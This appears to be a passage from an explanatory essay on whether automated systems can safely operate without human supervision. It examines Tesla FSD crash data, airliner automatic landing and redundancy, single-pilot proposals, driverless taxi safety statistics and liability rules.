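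The missing details matter most in individual cases. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public cannot tell whether the software stopped the car or how long the driver had to move it. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes further deaths in the federal records. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, but nobody outside the company and the agency can find out without the missing details.

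The federal counts can also make these systems look more dangerous than they are. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reports that crashes in which airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance rose by 160% on highways, to 536, and by 186% on other roads, to 414, in the first nine months of 2026, and argues that crashes grew faster than mileage. But the share of FSD miles driven away from highways also rose, from 36% to 42%. At FSD's 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise the average crash rate by about 7%. Even if a rising crash rate showed that FSD was getting worse, it would not support the title's claim that FSD has become more dangerous than manual driving.

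Investigators look for specific defects rather than measuring a system's overall effect on crashes. NHTSA's investigation of FSD running red lights and missing stop signs began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million Teslas. A system with such a defect can still reduce crashes overall if it prevents more crashes elsewhere than it causes at junctions. The defect would still need fixing, because the people it endangers are often in other cars and never agreed to the risk.

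### Results and decisions in Europe

FSD reached European customers in April 2026, after the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it. Tesla needed exemptions from UN rules on driver assistance. For example, it asked to let FSD start manoeuvres by itself without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided the car can monitor them visually. It also asked to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to keep up with traffic. To get the exemptions, Tesla had to show that the system was at least as safe as the rules require.

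RDW and Tesla spent several months auditing the North American collision data. They checked whether FSD was on in each crash, removed duplicates and compared the records with the cars' telemetry. The audit makes the counts more trustworthy, but it cannot correct for the fact that drivers choose when to use the system.

Tesla also submitted results from 793,000 miles of tests in eight European countries, in which it attributed no collisions to FSD. This adds little evidence because trained staff supervised the tests and the distance was short. Manually driven Teslas in North America would average about 1.6 major and minor collisions over that distance, with a one in five chance of having none.

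The first customer results from the Netherlands show how road type and small numbers can distort a safety comparison. According to Tesla North (2026), cars using FSD had no collisions in 16.6 million kilometres on highways between 10 April and 5 June, and three in 7 million kilometres on other roads. Manually driven Teslas had 33 in 158.7 million kilometres on highways and 109 in 152.9 million on other roads. Tesla announced 3.5 times fewer collisions with FSD. But 70% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 51% of the manual distance. With the manual mix of roads, FSD would have had about 2.2 times fewer collisions. At the manual rate, one would expect five collisions in the 7 million kilometres FSD drove on other roads, and a system no better than manual driving would have three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

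By late July, the difference was too large to attribute to chance. In data from five countries reported by EVWire (2026), FSD had no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres, while manual driving had 88 in 429.3 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine, and the probability of having none would be about one in 5,000. On other roads, FSD had six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres, a rate that Tesla says is 2.8 times lower than for manual driving.

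The multiples are unstable. 凤凰网's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, gives Tesla's highway figure as 8.5 times safer. No ratio can be calculated when one side has zero collisions, and 8.5 is roughly the result of assuming one collision instead. Tesla's overall figure was 5.2 in July and 4.1 about a month later, according to Hesse (2026), in *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor*. A few extra collisions can cause a change of that size.

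Raw collision counts are an even worse measure of safety because they don't account for distance driven. Matta reports in *150 vs. 1* that, on Belgian roads other than highways, there was one collision with FSD and 150 in manually driven Teslas. The two would have the same collision rate if people drove 150 kilometres manually for every kilometre with FSD.

Denmark, Belgium, Estonia and Lithuania followed the Netherlands in approving FSD, while France refused over safety concerns and Sweden expressed similar doubts. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of figures that Tesla gave the Swedish and Dutch authorities and that researchers considered misleading. In an email to Swedish regulators, a Tesla manager wrote that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. According to Carscoops, those numbers were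 based on the assumption that every vehicle in the United States became a Tesla using FSD. The Swedish Transport Agency answered that it would "look behind headline figures".

The data Tesla prepared for regulators are much better than that email. They separate road types, use the company's own cars as the benchmark and list the factors that weren't controlled for. They give a regulator reasonable grounds to think that attentive drivers crash less with FSD, but not to accept the size of the benefit. In late September 2026, Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?* reported that seven EU countries had approved the system and that a decision for the whole EU was still to come.

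## What it takes to remove the supervisor

A system that nobody supervises has to detect its own faults, recognise conditions it cannot handle, and bring the vehicle to a safe state. Aircraft engineers first faced this problem when they tried to automate airliner landings in fog, where pilots could not see well enough to correct a mistake.

### Landing in fog

In the years after the Second World War, fog could close London's Heathrow airport for days, and British European Airways had several accidents while landing in poor visibility. The British government set up a Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945–46 to work on the problem.

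An instrument landing system's radio beams could then guide an aircraft reliably only down to about 200 feet, and the lower an aircraft gets, the less room it has to correct an error. On a normal three-degree approach, an aircraft at 300 feet is about 5,700 feet from touchdown. A small sideways correction that takes ten seconds at 180 knots uses about 3,000 feet, so the aircraft can finish it before touchdown. At 100 feet, the aircraft is only about 1,900 feet from touchdown, which is too close to finish the same correction.

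*Blind Landing*, by the unit's superintendent, Charnley, describes a system that first followed the radio beams, then switched to two more accurate aids, a magnetic cable for sideways guidance and a radio altimeter for height. In December 1962 the aviation minister told Parliament that the system had made over 10,000 safe landings and was entering service with Royal Air Force bombers (Hansard, 1962).

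Airlines introduced automatic landing in stages. On 10 June 1965, a British European Airways Trident carrying 80 passengers made what a trade journal report, *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), calls an "Autoflare" landing at Heathrow. In an autoflare, the automation raises the nose just before touchdown while a pilot still steers. People often call this flight the first automatic landing in airline service, but a pilots' forum thread, *The first autoland in commercial service?*, quotes an Airbus magazine that dates the first fully automatic landing with passengers to 9 January 1969, by a French Caravelle at Paris-Orly. The Trident had made a complete automatic landing on a test flight in March 1964.

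### Two channels or three

Charnley's system had a single channel, meaning one chain of sensors, computer and servos. A fault just above the runway could push a control surface all the way to one side before the pilots had time to react.

A second channel lets the system detect such a fault. As with paired sensors, the system cannot identify which channel is right, so it disconnects and leaves the aircraft roughly in balance. This fail-passive design prevents the violent movement, but a pilot still has to land or climb away. The Trident's autoflare equipment in 1965 had two channels, which was acceptable because its pilots could already see the runway.

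If the pilots may be unable to see the runway before touchdown, the autopilot must be able to finish the landing after a fault without their help. Engineers call such a system fail-operational. The Trident's later autopilot had three channels, and if one differed from the other two, the system disconnected it. The Vickers VC10 instead had two pairs of channels. If the two channels in one pair disagreed, the other pair took over.

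In a typical modern system, the computers test themselves and their sensors before the final approach, and the display shows the crew if a fully automatic landing is unavailable. If a fault appears above the decision height, where the crew must choose whether to continue, they can abandon the landing or, in good enough visibility, use a less demanding kind of approach. If a fault appears below that height, the two healthy channels complete the landing. Even a fail-operational system like this can handle only the faults its designers planned for, and if the outputs of those two channels then conflict, it disconnects and the pilots have to take over at once.

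### One accident in ten million landings

British engineers aimed for at most one fatal accident caused by the system per ten million landings. Test landings alone could not have shown that they met this target.

Suppose a system has a chance p of failing on each landing. The chance that n landings all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

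e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n attempts, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 10,000 landings without a failure, the limit is about one failure in 3,300 landings, which is 3,000 times the British target. Demonstrating the target directly would have taken 30 million landings without an accident.

Engineers instead calculated the risk from the failure rates of the parts. In an invented example, each channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the critical part of the landing lasts 36 seconds, a hundredth of an hour.

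| Arrangement | Chance of losing the system in those 36 seconds |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two of three channels fail independently | 3 in 10 billion |
| Three channels, with 1% of each channel's failures from a shared cause | About 1 in 10 million |

A single channel is 100 times as likely to fail as the target allows. Three independent channels easily meet the target, but if just 1% of failures have a shared cause, those failures alone reach the limit. The calculation also depends on the self-test just before landing. If faults could have built up unnoticed for an hour, the chance of losing two channels would rise to 3 in a million, 30 times the target.

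Today's general standard for airliner systems is stricter still. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Such figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The aircraft on Qantas Flight 72 had three sources of angle-of-attack data, but a software flaw that the designers had not foreseen still put it into a dive.

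### What automatic landing still needs

Even an aircraft with three working channels can land itself only on a runway with high-quality radio beams. Controllers also have to keep other aircraft and vehicles away from the transmitters, because metal nearby can distort the signal. To keep the area clear, they leave more space between arrivals. When fog covered Heathrow in December 2006, landings fell from about 60 an hour to 30, although most of the airlines there had suitable aircraft.

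Runways suitable for automatic landing were once rare. When British Airways ordered the Boeing 757, its domestic network had 12, while all of North America had two or three. Wind also restricts automatic landing. A Boeing 747-400 may land automatically in a crosswind of up to 25 knots, but only up to five knots with one engine out.

In an automatic landing, the crew choose the runway, check the equipment and weather, set up the approach and watch it to the end. The system is fail-operational for less than a minute, and only on a prepared runway. This shows that a machine can work without human correction for a short time, but pilots still decide when conditions allow it.

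### Landing without a pilot

Garmin's Autoland, for private and business aircraft, must also make those decisions. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if it detects an emergency. It weighs weather, fuel and runway length, picks an airport, tells controllers what it is doing, lands and stops the engines. The FAA first certified it in May 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), but it had been used in only one recorded emergency.

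That emergency happened on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilot lost contact with controllers and the system activated, according to the FAA, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Autoland landed the aircraft safely near Denver with two pilots and no passengers on board.

The system automatically radioed that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were fit and left it engaged as a "conservative judgment", according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes the operator thanking them for their "exceptional judgment". The landing is good evidence that the system works outside tests. But the pilots could have intervened, so there is still no recorded case of the system saving an aircraft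 whose pilot could not fly.

An emergency system also has an easier standard to meet than an airliner's automation. If the only pilot has collapsed, the alternative to Autoland is probably a crash. A system that succeeded 19 times out of 20 would save most of those aircraft, but failing once in 20 ordinary flights would be unacceptable. Autoland's certification is therefore not evidence that a healthy pilot can be safely removed.

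### One pilot at the controls

Airbus and the business jet maker Dassault have proposed the more modest step of leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. Regulators call this extended minimum crew operations. EASA commissioned a study of whether it could be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit throughout.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on simulator experiments, a survey of pilots and earlier research. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot would fly alone with the autopilot on for two to two and a half hours at a time while the other rested, and would wake the other if anything serious happened. Pilots may already nap in their cockpit seats, but for no more than 45 minutes.

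The pilot left awake may fall asleep. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. A colleague in the next seat notices when something is wrong. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect it. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could do this as well as a colleague. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes instead, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights have no flight attendants.

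Waking the second pilot doesn't restore a normal crew straight away. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and many pilots in the experiments thought it unrealistic for a woken pilot to stay out of decisions for a fixed time during an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

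The lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. One participant, dealing with a passenger's medical emergency, chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew found the mistake only when the second pilot came back. Crews did handle an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal flight, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

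Rutten and colleagues conclude that equal safety with a lone pilot "can currently not be demonstrated". They could not judge whether the systems meant to support that pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. This conclusion is weaker than a finding that the idea is dangerous, but the manufacturers still have the burden of proof because they want to change an arrangement that already works well.

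Pilots' unions reject flying with only one pilot in the cockpit. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), argues that it would remove a layer of checking to save money, tire the remaining pilot and deprive new pilots of time with experienced colleagues. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announces that ITF has joined a campaign called Safety Starts with 2. In The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*, one captain said he would not feel comfortable as a passenger on such a flight.

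Airbus replied in 2023 that it was not looking at reducing the number of pilots on board. It told FlightGlobal that two pilots would take turns to rest, and that crews of three or four on longer flights would benefit too. The unions expect airlines to replace crews of three with crews of two. The EASA study supports their view, since it describes the aim as reducing the number of pilots required on long-haul flights. But it also found that airlines would probably save little unless regulators let crews work longer shifts.

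The study deserves more weight than either the unions, which have jobs to protect, or Airbus, which has aircraft to sell. It supports the unions on fatigue and cross-checking, but not their claim that automation can never make up for the missing pilot, because it found only that no adequate substitute exists yet.

Regulators have become more cautious about reducing flight crews. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that EASA has postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030. The agency now wants evidence that new cockpit technology benefits two-pilot crews before anyone considers flying with fewer pilots. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) judges that this effectively halts proposals for smaller crews. In the United States, the FAA has withdrawn exemptions that let pilots fly certain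 Cessna Citation business jets alone, after fatal accidents and widespread violations of the exemptions' conditions, according to *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026).

### Cars that ask for help

A Level 3 car has to detect that it is reaching its limits early enough to alert a driver who is reading or watching a film and give them time to take over.

UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, normally requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German authorities approved in 2021, was at first limited to motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. The regulation now allows speeds up to 130 km/h, at which a car covers 361 metres in the same time,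 so it has to detect problems much further ahead.

Judging by the takeover experiments, ten seconds is more than enough time for the average driver to take over, but too little for some. A Level 3 car therefore needs to be able to stop safely without the driver, with enough working sensors, brakes and steering to do so after a fault. In this respect it is more like a fail-operational landing system than a Level 2 car.

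### Cars with nobody at the wheel

A driverless taxi cannot hand control to its passenger, but unlike an aircraft in flight, it can stop. After a fault, it needs to keep working only for the seconds or minutes it takes to park safely, not for hours, so a second fault matters only if it happens in that time.

A driverless car has to choose a suitable moment and place to stop. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over for safety, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her further.

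Remote staff can help a driverless taxi that is unsure what to do. At Waymo, they answer the car's questions or suggest a path, but the car still does the driving. They don't supervise the way a Level 2 driver does, because nobody expects them to catch a sudden error. The arrangement works as long as few cars need help at once.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars asked staff to confirm, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer, so cars waited in the road and blocked traffic. This was a common-cause failure like those that defeat backup channels in an aircraft, because one event made many cars need help and overloaded the people who were supposed to give it.

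### What driverless crash records show

Waymo has published the most careful comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, covers driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. No one was at the wheel for any of the 56.7 million miles. The researchers adjusted the human crash rates to reflect where in each city Waymo's cars drove.

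| Crashes | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections, with any injury | 96% fewer |
| Injuring pedestrians | 92% fewer |
| Injuring cyclists | 82% fewer |
| Injuring motorcyclists | 82% fewer |
| All types, with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% fewer |

Kusano and colleagues found no crash type in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than human drivers. The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. The researchers work for Waymo, but companies must report crashes of driverless cars to the US road safety regulator, so serious ones are hard to hide.

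The result applies to a fleet of well-maintained cars on city streets in places with little snow. The human benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers, so it is a fair test of whether replacing an average driver would prevent injuries, but a lenient test of whether Waymo drives better than a sober, careful person in a new car. Even so, the reductions are large enough to make this much stronger evidence that a car can drive safely alone than any record of supervised driving.

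Tesla has a much shorter record. In June 2025 it began carrying passengers in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 it started offering some rides without the employee. Electrek counted 14 crashes in federal reports up to mid-January and estimated that the cars had driven roughly 800,000 miles, which works out to about one crash every 57,000 miles.

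This rate cannot be compared with Waymo's injury figures because the federal reports include minor bumps and crashes that other drivers caused, Tesla withholds the descriptions needed to separate these from other crashes, and the mileage is an estimate. An employee was also on board for almost all of this distance, so most of the miles were supervised. They provide no evidence that Tesla's cars were ready to drive alone, but there are too few of them to measure how dangerous the cars would be without supervision.

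### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. In 2023 the United States had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need to cover about 240 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. American drivers together cover that distance in about 40 minutes, but 1,000 driverless taxis each driving 150 miles a day would need more than four years.

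If anybody dies, the distance grows.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million |
| 1 | 376 million |
| 2 | 500 million |
| 3 | 615 million |

Even a very good system will often fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as the average driver would average 1.5 deaths per 238 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. Neither an early death nor an early stretch without one would show whether the fleet was safe. Over the 56.7 million miles that Kusano and colleagues studied, average drivers would be expected to have 0.7 deaths, with about an even chance of none.

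The comparison also needs a clear rule for which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's software was not at fault, but the human rate of 1.26 includes deaths like this one, so leaving it out of Waymo's count would be unfair to human drivers.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies update their software often, and an update may fix one fault and introduce another. If every major update restarted the count, no company would ever finish, but if the count never restarted, a company could rely on miles driven by software it no longer uses. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying injuries, which are common enough to measure, and assuming that deaths will fall as well. That assumption is reasonable for Waymo, but a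 system could prevent many minor crashes while making a rare, severe kind more likely.

Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with FSD (Supervised), far more than the 240 million needed. Those miles don't count towards the total, because a driver was there to prevent deaths. To use them, somebody would have to judge, for each intervention, what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

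Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover of its test cars, and found that more than 99.9% of cases would have led to no contact. Because so few takeovers prevent a crash, misjudging a small share of them can greatly distort the estimated crash rate. Suppose drivers take over a million times, and 2,000 of those takeovers prevent a crash. If reviewers identify only 1,000 of the 2,000, they have misjudged just 0.1% of all takeovers, but their estimate of how often the car would crash without a supervisor is half the true rate.

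Supervised miles are still valuable for finding faults. Engineers can learn from a single intervention that the car misreads a certain kind of junction. They can use such faults to prove that a system is not ready, but a low number of interventions is much weaker evidence that it is ready, since drivers may have avoided the places where it struggles.

### Who answers for a crash

When a person no longer has to watch, it makes little sense to blame that person for what the machine does. At Level 2, the driver carries most of the responsibility, but not always all of it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

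Level 3 needs a rule for when responsibility shifts between the company and the driver. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while an approved self-driving feature is in control. The company behind the feature is accountable to the regulator for how it drives. If the car signals the person to take over, the protection lasts until a set transition period ends. Without this period, the company could escape blame by handing back control a second before a crash. Under an earlier British law, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured person does not have to prove a software defect.

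Removing the driver makes it harder to issue a traffic ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to fine. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the company a notice of the violation instead.

These rules give companies a financial reason to be honest about what their systems can do. A carmaker that removes the supervisor takes on most of the cost of its system's errors, much of which falls on customers when the product is called supervised. Its willingness to do this suggests that it is confident in the system, but only driverless miles can show whether that confidence is justified.
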